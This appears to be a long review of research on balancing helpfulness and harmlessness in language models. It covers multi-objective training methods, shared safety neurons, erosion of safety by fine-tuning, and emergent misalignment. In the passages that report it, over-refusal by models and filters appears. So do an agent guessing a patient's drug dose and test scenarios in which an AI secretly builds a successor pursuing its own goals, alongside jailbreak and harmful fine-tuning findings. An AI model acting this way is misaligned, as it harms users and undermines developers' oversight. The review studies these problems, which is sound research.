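This can favor one aim even when another direction would improve both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt an earlier method that looks near g₀ for the direction with the best result for whichever aim improves least. It calculates two correction weights, p₁ and p₂, combines the gradients into G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂, and follows

g₀ + c·‖g₀‖·G/‖G‖

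where c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. Their method, RACO, applies this to the DPO losses for the two aims and adds one step, which caps each p at the developer's weight w for that aim.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows why the cap matters. The developer gives the first aim a weight of 5%, but the correction gives it 69%, and the corrected step partly works against what the developer asked for. The cap reduces the 69% to 5%. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum had the lowest weighted loss, 0.20, compared with 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for the uncapped correction. The first aim did best under the uncapped correction and worst under the plain sum. None of the three results dominates another, so in this example the correction changed the balance between the aims without moving the front.

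Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero wherever RACO converges, so training on that loss alone could converge there too. RACO can take a different path and may reach a better one of these points, but it adds no new ones. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. The proof also does not guarantee that the final model is on the Pareto front.

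In the experiments, the training method seems to affect the trade-off. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short, and in 60% of the training pairs the better summary was the longer one. When the two aims were weighted unequally, the two baselines generally improved the favored aim at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. Both could improve because the aims agree in the other 40% of pairs.

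To test safety, the team trained four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with 4 billion parameters, on the Peking University group's comparisons. RACO had a better front than the baselines on all four models, as scored by that group's reward and cost models. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful, which by itself is a move along the front.

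When GPT-5.1 judged the responses under instructions to put harmlessness first, RACO won between 43% and 79% of comparisons, depending on the model, weight and baseline. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which is so few that any win rate between about 39% and 61% could be due to chance.

### Tolerating a temporary loss

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that training can get stuck where gains on one aim cancel losses on the other, even though it could reach a better balance by first letting one aim get worse. This cannot happen if the policy can be any distribution over responses, because mixing in a little of the best policy always improves the penalized objective. When training does get stuck this way, the cause must be the network or the training algorithm.

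Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus (PLC), changes the advantages that PPO uses. For every token, it estimates one advantage for each aim, which measures how much better or worse than expected the token is for that aim. If the advantage for one aim is negative and the other aims gain overall, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

m = 2σ(−S/τ)

where S is the gain to the other aims and τ sets how sharply the multiplier falls. With only two aims, S is simply the other aim's advantage. The multiplier is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 as S grows.

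Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum is zero, so training doesn't change the token's probability. With τ = 0.5, m is 0.24 and the total becomes 0.38, so training makes the token more likely. Even if the harmlessness advantage were −4, the total would still be slightly positive, because m depends only on the size of the gain.

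This rule is risky for safety because it discounts harm most when the harmful token is most useful. It also gives a very safe token credit even if the token is unhelpful. Tan and colleagues prove that the discount fades, but their proof assumes that the advantages shrink toward zero near the end of training. They acknowledge that the discount might stay active for a long time in practice.

In tests of PLC, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the responses from 0 to 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. The next best method that trained for both aims scored 5.18 and 8.87; it looks for training steps that improve every aim. A rewarded soup scored 4.03 and 8.33. Without the discount, PLC is roughly a weighted sum, and its rewards leveled off at a lower value.

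Whether PLC moved the front depends on which model does the scoring. The small GPT-2 reward models used in training scored one single-objective policy well above PLC on harmlessness, at 1.12 against 0.18. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated PLC higher, at 9.28 against 8.71. However, its ratings may not be very sensitive to a model's capability, because a 1-billion-parameter model trained with PLC matched the 8-billion one, with 5.83 for helpfulness and 9.29 for harmlessness.

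### A second model that gives feedback

Many systems run a separate safety filter that replaces any response it flags as unsafe with a refusal. This also discards the useful parts of the response, and the filter can never correct an over-refusal. WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the filter with a second model that checks whether the first model's answer is unsafe or an over-refusal. If it is either, the second model writes advice, and the first uses it to revise the answer once.

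Another language model supplies the training signal. The answering model earns 1 point for a response that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and nothing otherwise. The feedback model earns

0.65 · improvement · correct + 0.25 · correct + 0.1 · format

Here "improvement" is the revised answer's reward minus the original's, "correct" is 1 if the feedback model judged the original answer correctly, and "format" is 1 if its output was readable. Advice that turns an over-refusal into a good answer can therefore earn the full point. In the first stage, only the feedback model trains. In the second, both models train and the separate 0.25 term is removed.

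Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on 10,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but sensitive-sounding ones from OR-Bench. The table gives average rates over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts.

| System | Unsafe responses | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Starting model with a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
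| One model trained on the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same, with a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Feedback without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter reduces unsafe responses but increases over-refusals. Training a single model greatly improves both rates, so the starting model was well short of the Pareto front and much of its apparent trade-off was avoidable. Compared with that single model, the feedback model cuts unsafe responses by more than two thirds but lowers over-refusals by only 1 percentage point.

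The content of the advice matters most for over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues also gave the untrained answering model fixed sentences based on the correct verdicts, such as an instruction not to refuse. This cut unsafe responses to 7.0% but left over-refusals at 16.6%. The researchers suggest that a model needs a reason before it will write something that looks risky.

Part of the improvement came from the similarity between the test and training prompts. Over-refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on a separate part of OR-Bench, but only from 6.0% to 5.4% on the harmless prompts in FORTRESS, a benchmark not used in training. The starting model rarely refused the FORTRESS prompts, so it had less room to improve. The safety gains transferred much better. Unsafe responses to FORTRESS attacks fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, compared with 22.8% for the single trained model.

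WaltzRL also uses more computation, so it is not strictly on the same front as a single model. The extra computation is small on ordinary requests, because the feedback model triggered a revision on only 6.7% of general instructions. Even in the hardest safety and over-refusal tests, it triggered one on fewer than half of the prompts. However, the over-refusal rate counts only refusals and does not measure how useful the other answers are.

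### What a measured front depends on

A Pareto front measured in an experiment consists of the best models the researchers trained. If the baselines were not fully optimized, a method that only optimizes better will appear to move the front.

The measured trade-off also depends on the mix of test prompts. In the earlier example with three responses, tightening the limit until the harmful answer was rare lowered the average reward from 1.74 to 0.92. If only a tenth of the test prompts were like that one and the rest had equal costs for all responses, the same change would lower the average by just 0.08. The trade-off would look ten times smaller, even though the loss in reward on each prompt with a conflict would be the same.

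Scorers can distort the comparison in a similar way. RACO's harmlessness scores came from a cost model, and an earlier cost model from the same group wrongly flagged most safe responses in a test by Pandit and colleagues. A method that trains a model to avoid whatever a scorer with this flaw penalizes would appear to improve harmlessness without making the model any safer.

The evidence is also narrow. MORA, RACO and PLC all took their safety comparisons or prompts from Anthropic or the Peking University group, and none of the four methods was tested on a model larger than about 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's safe-completions improved both safety and helpfulness in more capable models, in a controlled comparison that used human reviewers.

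## Do the two objectives use the same parts of the network?

Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness cannot show whether joint training links the two objectives within a network, so several groups have examined the internals of trained networks. Many start with neurons, the units in a network's layers that each output a number, called an activation, for each token. If the same neurons matter for both objectives, training for one could disturb the other, but a shared neuron may play a different role in each.

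### Shared neurons in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most direct test, using reward models. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, each three times on helpfulness, three times on harmlessness and three times on both, for a total of 54 models.

The mixed models kept only 57% of what the single-objective models, or specialists, got right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures may exaggerate the loss, because the specialists often have opposite tendencies, so on many tasks nearly every item was answered correctly by at least one of them. On XSTest's safe prompts, for example, the helpful models were right 91% of the time and the harmless ones 6%. The percentages therefore measure little more than the mixed models' plain accuracy, which averaged 50% on helpfulness tasks and 61% on harmlessness tasks.

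The conflict looks milder when measured by accuracy on held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data. Five of the six networks scored 3.5 to 6 points lower after mixed training than the average of their two specialists. The largest, a SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, lost only about 1 point, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the conflict shrinks in larger reward models.

Tanwar and Atanasova identified the important neurons for each objective by averaging each neuron's activation over that objective's data and taking the top 10%. Of all the neurons that were important in at least one of the two specialists, about 50% were important in both. Since the two sets are the same size, each specialist shared about two thirds of its important neurons with the other. The 50% overlap compares with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. That baseline is high because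 the important neurons cluster in the late layers; if they were spread evenly, it would be about 5%.

The researchers then set groups of neurons to zero in the mixed models.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% correct | 50.5% correct |
| Important to both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Important only to the harmless specialist | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
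| Important only to the helpful specialist | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

With 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which is too small a difference to explain these gaps.

The 4.4-point average combines losses on some tests with gains on others. Accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions and rose by 4 to 15 points on adversarial tests in which the worse response looks more helpful. On most of these adversarial tests, the mixed models had started at only 20% to 23%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so damage alone can raise a scorer's accuracy on them.

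This also weakens Tanwar and Atanasova's inference that the important neurons in the helpful specialists suppress harmlessness. Removing those neurons lowered the specialists' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. But the specialists had started far below chance on most harmlessness tasks, where damage alone would also have raised their accuracy.

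A patching test gives better evidence of conflict. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones, so the shared neurons usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions depending on which specialist supplied the activations. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which don't clearly show conflict.

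All of this comes from small models and a single dataset. It also concerns only reward models, not policies.

### Safety neurons in chat models

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar overlap in models that write responses. They used versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They taught each model to follow instructions, then trained a copy for harmlessness with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between each model and its copy.

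To test whether the top neurons cause safe behavior, they had the less safe version write responses and replaced those neurons' activations at every token with the safer version's. Replacing 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, reproduced more than 90% of the safer version's performance. Replacing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced almost the same set of neurons.

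The team repeated the procedure with other preference data. The ranking for helpfulness correlated strongly with the ranking for harmlessness, while the rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated much less with either. The weaker correlations are a useful control because they suggest that preference training does not rely on the same neurons for every goal.

About 15,000 neurons were important for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The next table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from one specialist into the other. They scored the responses with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models.

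| Model | Helpful into harmless: reward | Helpful into harmless: cost | Harmless into helpful: reward | Harmless into helpful: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.3 | +9.7 | −3.5 | −12.9 |
| Mistral | +7.3 | +7.4 | −1.1 | −11.9 |
| Gemma | +2.1 | +2.8 | −2.9 | −8.3 |

In every case, gaining on one aim meant losing on the other. The researchers conclude that the trade-off arises because the two aims need different activations from the same neurons. But the trade-off is uneven, so helpfulness and harmlessness are not opposite ends of a single scale in these neurons. In Mistral, the helpful specialist's activations raised the reward by 7.3 points, while the harmless specialist's lowered it by only 1.1 and cut the cost by 11.9.

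Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the overlap. The training method could only scale existing activations up or down, so it could not create separate neurons for each objective. The test prompts also came from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to draw out unsafe answers, and the two objectives conflict more on such prompts than on ordinary requests.

### Interference and dependence

Two behaviors can share neurons without disturbing each other because a network uses combinations of activations. Suppose two neurons feed a signal that makes refusal more likely, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Ordinary requests activate both neurons at 1, so the signal is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Dangerous requests activate only the first neuron, so the signal is 0.5.

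If training changes the weights to 2 and −2, the signal for dangerous requests rises to 2 and the signal for ordinary requests stays at 0. The model treats ordinary requests as before, even though both kinds of request use the first neuron and its weight changed. If training changes only the first weight to 2, the signal for ordinary requests rises to 1.5 and the model starts to over-refuse. So whether two behaviors interfere depends on how training changes the neurons they share, as well as on how many they share.

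Real networks can also use the same neurons in different combinations. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared translation models trained separately on different language pairs. The models activated largely the same neurons, but the main patterns of activity in their upper layers differed substantially.

Interference is also different from dependence. Two behaviors interfere when improving one makes the other worse. If helpfulness depended on harmlessness, a model that became more harmful would also become less helpful. On their test prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the harmless specialist became more helpful as it became more harmful.

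When Tanwar and Atanasova set the shared neurons to zero, both average scores fell. This looks more like dependence, but zeroing a neuron destroys everything the network uses it for, so both scores could fall even if neither behavior needed the other. Testing for dependence requires removing one behavior selectively and checking whether the other remains.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

The network represents parts of harmlessness separately from one another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied directions, which are patterns of increases and decreases across many activations. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

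At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the end of the full prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction, and doing the same with accepted and refused requests gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

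Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for the cake to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

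Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its ability to recognize them. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the models' activations, hardly changed. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, have a similar effect. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

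Later work supports the distinction, although its size varies. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between the directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity varies by layer and that the directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

*HARC* also describes a fine-tuning method that couples the recognition and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had left recognition and refusal only loosely connected. These results distinguish two parts of harmlessness, but none compares either direction with helpfulness, so they don't show whether harmlessness and helpfulness are separate in the network.

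### Is there a separate region for safety?

If safety training changed only a separate set of directions in the parameters, developers could protect those directions during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. For each model, they subtracted the parameters before alignment training from those after it, and broke the difference into its main directions.

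They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful answers, and used the alignment directions to filter the resulting changes. If safety had its own region, a filter could block the harm and keep the improvement in mathematics. For Qwen 2.5 3B, training without a filter raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a filter that let through half the directions, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69. About a third of the accuracy gain and about two fifths of the increase in harmfulness remained, so the filter was not selective.

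Other comparisons gave the same result. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

This need not contradict the evidence for a harmfulness direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation in activations, and much of that variation may reflect things like topic and style. A single direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could exist without affecting the overlap much. They also used mathematics as the useful task, so the study provides little evidence about how safety relates to helpfulness on sensitive requests.

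### Training in directions that ordinary tasks barely use

Even if training does not normally keep safety separate, an algorithm can force it to. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a constraint on each layer. Let W be a layer's weights and K the inputs that the layer receives on general tasks, so its outputs are V = WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ and ΔK = 0, then

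(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = V

The outputs on those inputs stay the same. In the refusal example, the first weight rises by 1.5 and the second falls by 1.5, so the effects cancel whenever both neurons have an activation of 1. If every layer meets the condition, each passes the same inputs as before to the next, so the whole network's behavior on the sampled tasks doesn't change.

Few directions satisfy ΔK = 0 exactly, so the method, NSPO, keeps those along which the general inputs have very small components. It finds these directions using 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code. At each step of reinforcement learning, it removes the part of the safety gradient that lies outside these directions. NSPO has no KL penalty because this projection already limits side effects.

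The table shows results before and after training. For the two attack tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, lower is better. The other columns cover general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval).

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 7.5% | 34.2% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.2% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 27.1% | 93.2% |
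| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 13.8% | 41.9% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 0.5% | 19.5% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

The same reinforcement learning without the projection or a KL penalty also made the models much safer, but it significantly reduced their general abilities. Adding a KL penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Unconstrained safety training evidently changes the models along directions that general tasks use, although most of the safety improvement can be achieved without doing so.

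The two objectives seem to share some directions. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined, because fewer directions were left for safety training. A stricter threshold for what counts as a small input had the same effect. If safety had directions entirely to itself, protecting more of the others would not make the model less safe.

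Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply the idea to gradients instead of layer inputs. Their method computes the gradients for small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, and turns them into perpendicular unit directions u₁ and u₂. It then removes these directions from the safety gradient g:

g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂

The brackets measure how far g points along each direction. A very small step along what remains of g leaves the losses on the reference examples unchanged, but a larger step may change them.

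The next table compares DPO with and without this projection. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and StrongReject tests how well it resists harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Training | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 41.2 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO with projection | 63.8 | 85.9 |
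| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO with projection | 63.4 | 72.6 |

On Llama, the projection preserved most of the ability to follow instructions but lost more than a quarter of the safety gain. On Qwen, it did slightly better on instructions and clearly better on safety. The protected directions also shift during training. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps for Qwen, accuracy on a test of factual questions was 3.4%, but it was only 1.5%, about the same as with ordinary DPO, when they computed them once. General ability therefore does not seem to occupy a fixed region that a developer could find once and then avoid.

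Niu and colleagues test general ability on knowledge, mathematics, code and ordinary instructions, where helpfulness and harmlessness seldom conflict. The tests do not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could do well on all of them and still refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process.

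## Does joint training tie the two together or only balance them?

Shared neurons and directions are evidence that training for helpfulness or harmlessness can disturb the other, but not that a model has to be harmless to be helpful. Some researchers hope to create that dependence by training for both together, so that harmlessness becomes part of how the model helps and removing it would damage the model's helpfulness. Others expect a weighted sum or a constraint only to set a trade-off between the two behaviors, which later training can change.

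Much of this debate is about alignment, which means acting as people intend and covers more than harmlessness. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the researcher Quintin Pope argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process that matches the human one as closely as possible. The essay *Making alignment a law of the universe* proposes changing the training data so that being nice to people is useful to the model, just as knowing about gravity is. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of documents. It compares a model to an onion, in which later safety training can peel away risks near the surface but not those absorbed into the core during pretraining.

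On the other side, Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that when AI systems begin to work well far outside their training environments, their alignment will not extend with their abilities. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, gives two reasons for this. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, rewards general ability, but only carefully designed feedback rewards the right values. Ability also tends to correct itself. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. Code that relies on one of these answers will fail, and a capable model can trace the error. But if the model has learned to make users depend on it, no code will fail and reveal the mistake.

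The essay contrasts ability with values, but helpfulness involves both, because a model must be able and inclined to answer a question. Evidence that safety and ability can vary separately therefore applies to only part of helpfulness. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the wider dispute, attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

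Three tests can help settle the question for helpfulness and harmlessness: whether separately trained parts can reproduce the joint result, whether later training can remove one aim but leave the other, and whether harmlessness extends to new tasks as ability does.

### Can separate parts reproduce the joint result?

In the ideal case, joint training on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness gives the same policy as combining two specialists, one trained for each objective, by raising their probabilities to suitable powers and multiplying them. The same is true of training for helpfulness with a limit on average harmfulness, because the limit is equivalent to a weighted sum with a suitable weight.

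A reward that multiplies the two scores, as in OpenAI's safe-completions, behaves differently. Its ideal policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(h(x,y)·s(x,y)/β)

To split this into a helpfulness part and a safety part, one would need functions A and B such that exp(hs/β) = A(h)·B(s) for all scores. Suppose each score can be 0 or 1. The left side is 1 whenever either score is 0, so

A(0)·B(0) = A(0)·B(1) = A(1)·B(0) = 1

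These three values determine the fourth:

A(1)·B(1) = [A(1)·B(0)] · [A(0)·B(1)] / [A(0)·B(0)] = 1

But when both scores are 1, the left side is exp(1/β), which is always greater than 1. No such functions exist, so no choice of powers for the two specialists gives the ideal policy for the product.

The table shows the difference for four responses that the reference model gives equally often, with β = 0.5.

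| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Probability under an equally weighted sum | Probability under the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless and dangerous | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Useless and safe | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Useful and dangerous | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Useful and safe | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Under the sum, a useful response is 2.7 times as likely as a useless one, whether both are safe or both are dangerous. Under the product, it is 7.4 times as likely if both are safe, but no more likely if both are dangerous.

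Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s makes the reward for help depend on safety, but the network itself need not contain that dependence. A developer could get the same ideal policy from three separate components: a frozen reference model that writes responses, a helpfulness scorer and a safety scorer. The system would choose among the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(hs/β). If someone disconnected the safety scorer, the reference model and helpfulness scorer would still work.

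We cannot tell from an ideal policy whether two behaviors are coupled. In the ideal case, further training multiplies the current policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizes them. If two policies both give every response nonzero probability, training the old one with the reward r = β·log(π_new/π_old) produces exactly the new one. Any coupling must therefore come from how a real network stores the two behaviors and how training changes the network, and finding it requires experiments.

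### Does later training remove one and leave the other?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safety, though less than harmful data did. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety while leaving its general ability largely intact.

Ordinary fine-tuning could still weaken a model's safety in 2026. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on only 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, chosen either at random or to produce the least gradient conflict. The low-conflict examples did less damage than the random ones, but models trained on them still complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Conflicting gradients therefore make the loss of safety worse but are not its only cause.

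*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed causes. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a response, or a small share of the parameters. Models may also drift back toward what they learned in pretraining, which uses far more data.

Fine-tuning does not always cause this damage. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on clean Alpaca data and measured a harmfulness score of 5.0% both before and after. The effect seems to depend on the model, the amount of training and the test.

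If joint training makes harmlessness part of the model's ability, safety should last longer when it is introduced early in training. Maini and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for safety, rewrote moderately harmful ones to explain the danger, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also added texts that explain why certain behavior is wrong. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and afterwards complied with few harmful requests.

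The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning, for models each pretrained with one more kind of data than the last.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
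| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral explanations as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the models less safe, perhaps because they never learned how to respond to it. The team also marked harmful passages with a special tag. After the mathematics training, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time if the tags were present since pretraining, and about 30% if they appeared only during instruction tuning. On standard ability tests, the safety-pretrained models did about as well as ordinary ones.

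This is good evidence that safety data in pretraining make safety more durable. It is weaker evidence that mixing itself does so, because the models with safer pretraining also saw more safety data in total. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of data but varied when they were introduced, with only safe text before that point. With ordinary sampling, the model that started after 20% of pretraining was the safest after mathematics fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning was best only with a decoding method that uses the tags to avoid harmful continuations. Models that started earlier saw more safety data, so if quantity alone explained the results, the earliest start would have been best in both cases.

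*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) mixes the two more closely by inserting short reflections on safety between the sentences of pretraining documents. In models of the same size, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including those that use fine-tuning.

Safety can survive further training without being tied to a model's abilities. If mathematics training improves a model's mathematics and leaves its safety unchanged, then that ability can change independently of safety. No reported result from these pretraining experiments shows that removing the safety also removed the ability.

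Safety can also last when a developer adds it late and separately. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated tools and another model scores the result from 0 to 3 on each aim. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with

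persistence = [safety(safety, then helpfulness) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

For example, if the safety score is 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after both, the model trained on both has kept 84% of the safety gain, which is the average Plaut found. In the reverse order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived in one setting and 4% in another. Plaut does not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective.

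The result of joint training in Plaut's experiments fits the view that training only sets a balance between helpfulness and safety. Across all the training schedules, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on the average of both scores produced another point on that line. The training data did contain behavior that scored well on both aims, such as using the tools to gather information before acting. But the joint training set was much smaller than the others, so better data might have moved the models off the line.

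### Does harmlessness reach new tasks as ability does?

The four models did not start out safe, and neither did 15 other open models. Plaut had expected the four to be safe because their developers had already trained them for safety. In one task, a user asks an agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B found the patient's records, guessed a new dose and entered it. It scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Across all the tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.25 for helpfulness and 1.39 for safety.

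The models' ability therefore carried over to tool use better than their safety did. This may be partly because safety means something different in tool use. Refusing dangerous questions gives a model little practice in checking a dose, and guessing the dose may reflect carelessness rather than willingness to do harm. The gap is not inevitable, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety.

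In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which a model only becomes more willing to carry out harmful requests. Emergent misalignment affects the model's behavior on a much wider range of prompts. Nobody has tested the several proposed explanations against each other on the same models and data.

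Narrow fine-tuning spreads bad behavior unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. How far the bad behavior spreads thus seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with more severe effects in larger ones. Models could usually learn the narrow task without becoming misaligned, because they mastered it before the misalignment appeared. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task.

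These results suggest that harmful tendencies are linked to one another more closely than to ability. A small amount of data can shift many of them together. This makes alignment fragile, but good behavior might also be spread in the same way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems added to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of it. They tested the models on questions in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions, such as building a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly follows its own. On questions related to the documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions drawn from textbooks, which had no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

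The advantage persisted after further training. After all the models went through the same instruction tuning and DPO, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. But adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so the good behavior did not have to develop alongside most of the model's ability.

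OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a much narrower effect in a more capable model. After pretraining a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI trained one copy on the good examples in Tice and colleagues' documents and another on the bad. A third copy skipped this step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason, without any safety training. They did equally well on tests of science and programming.

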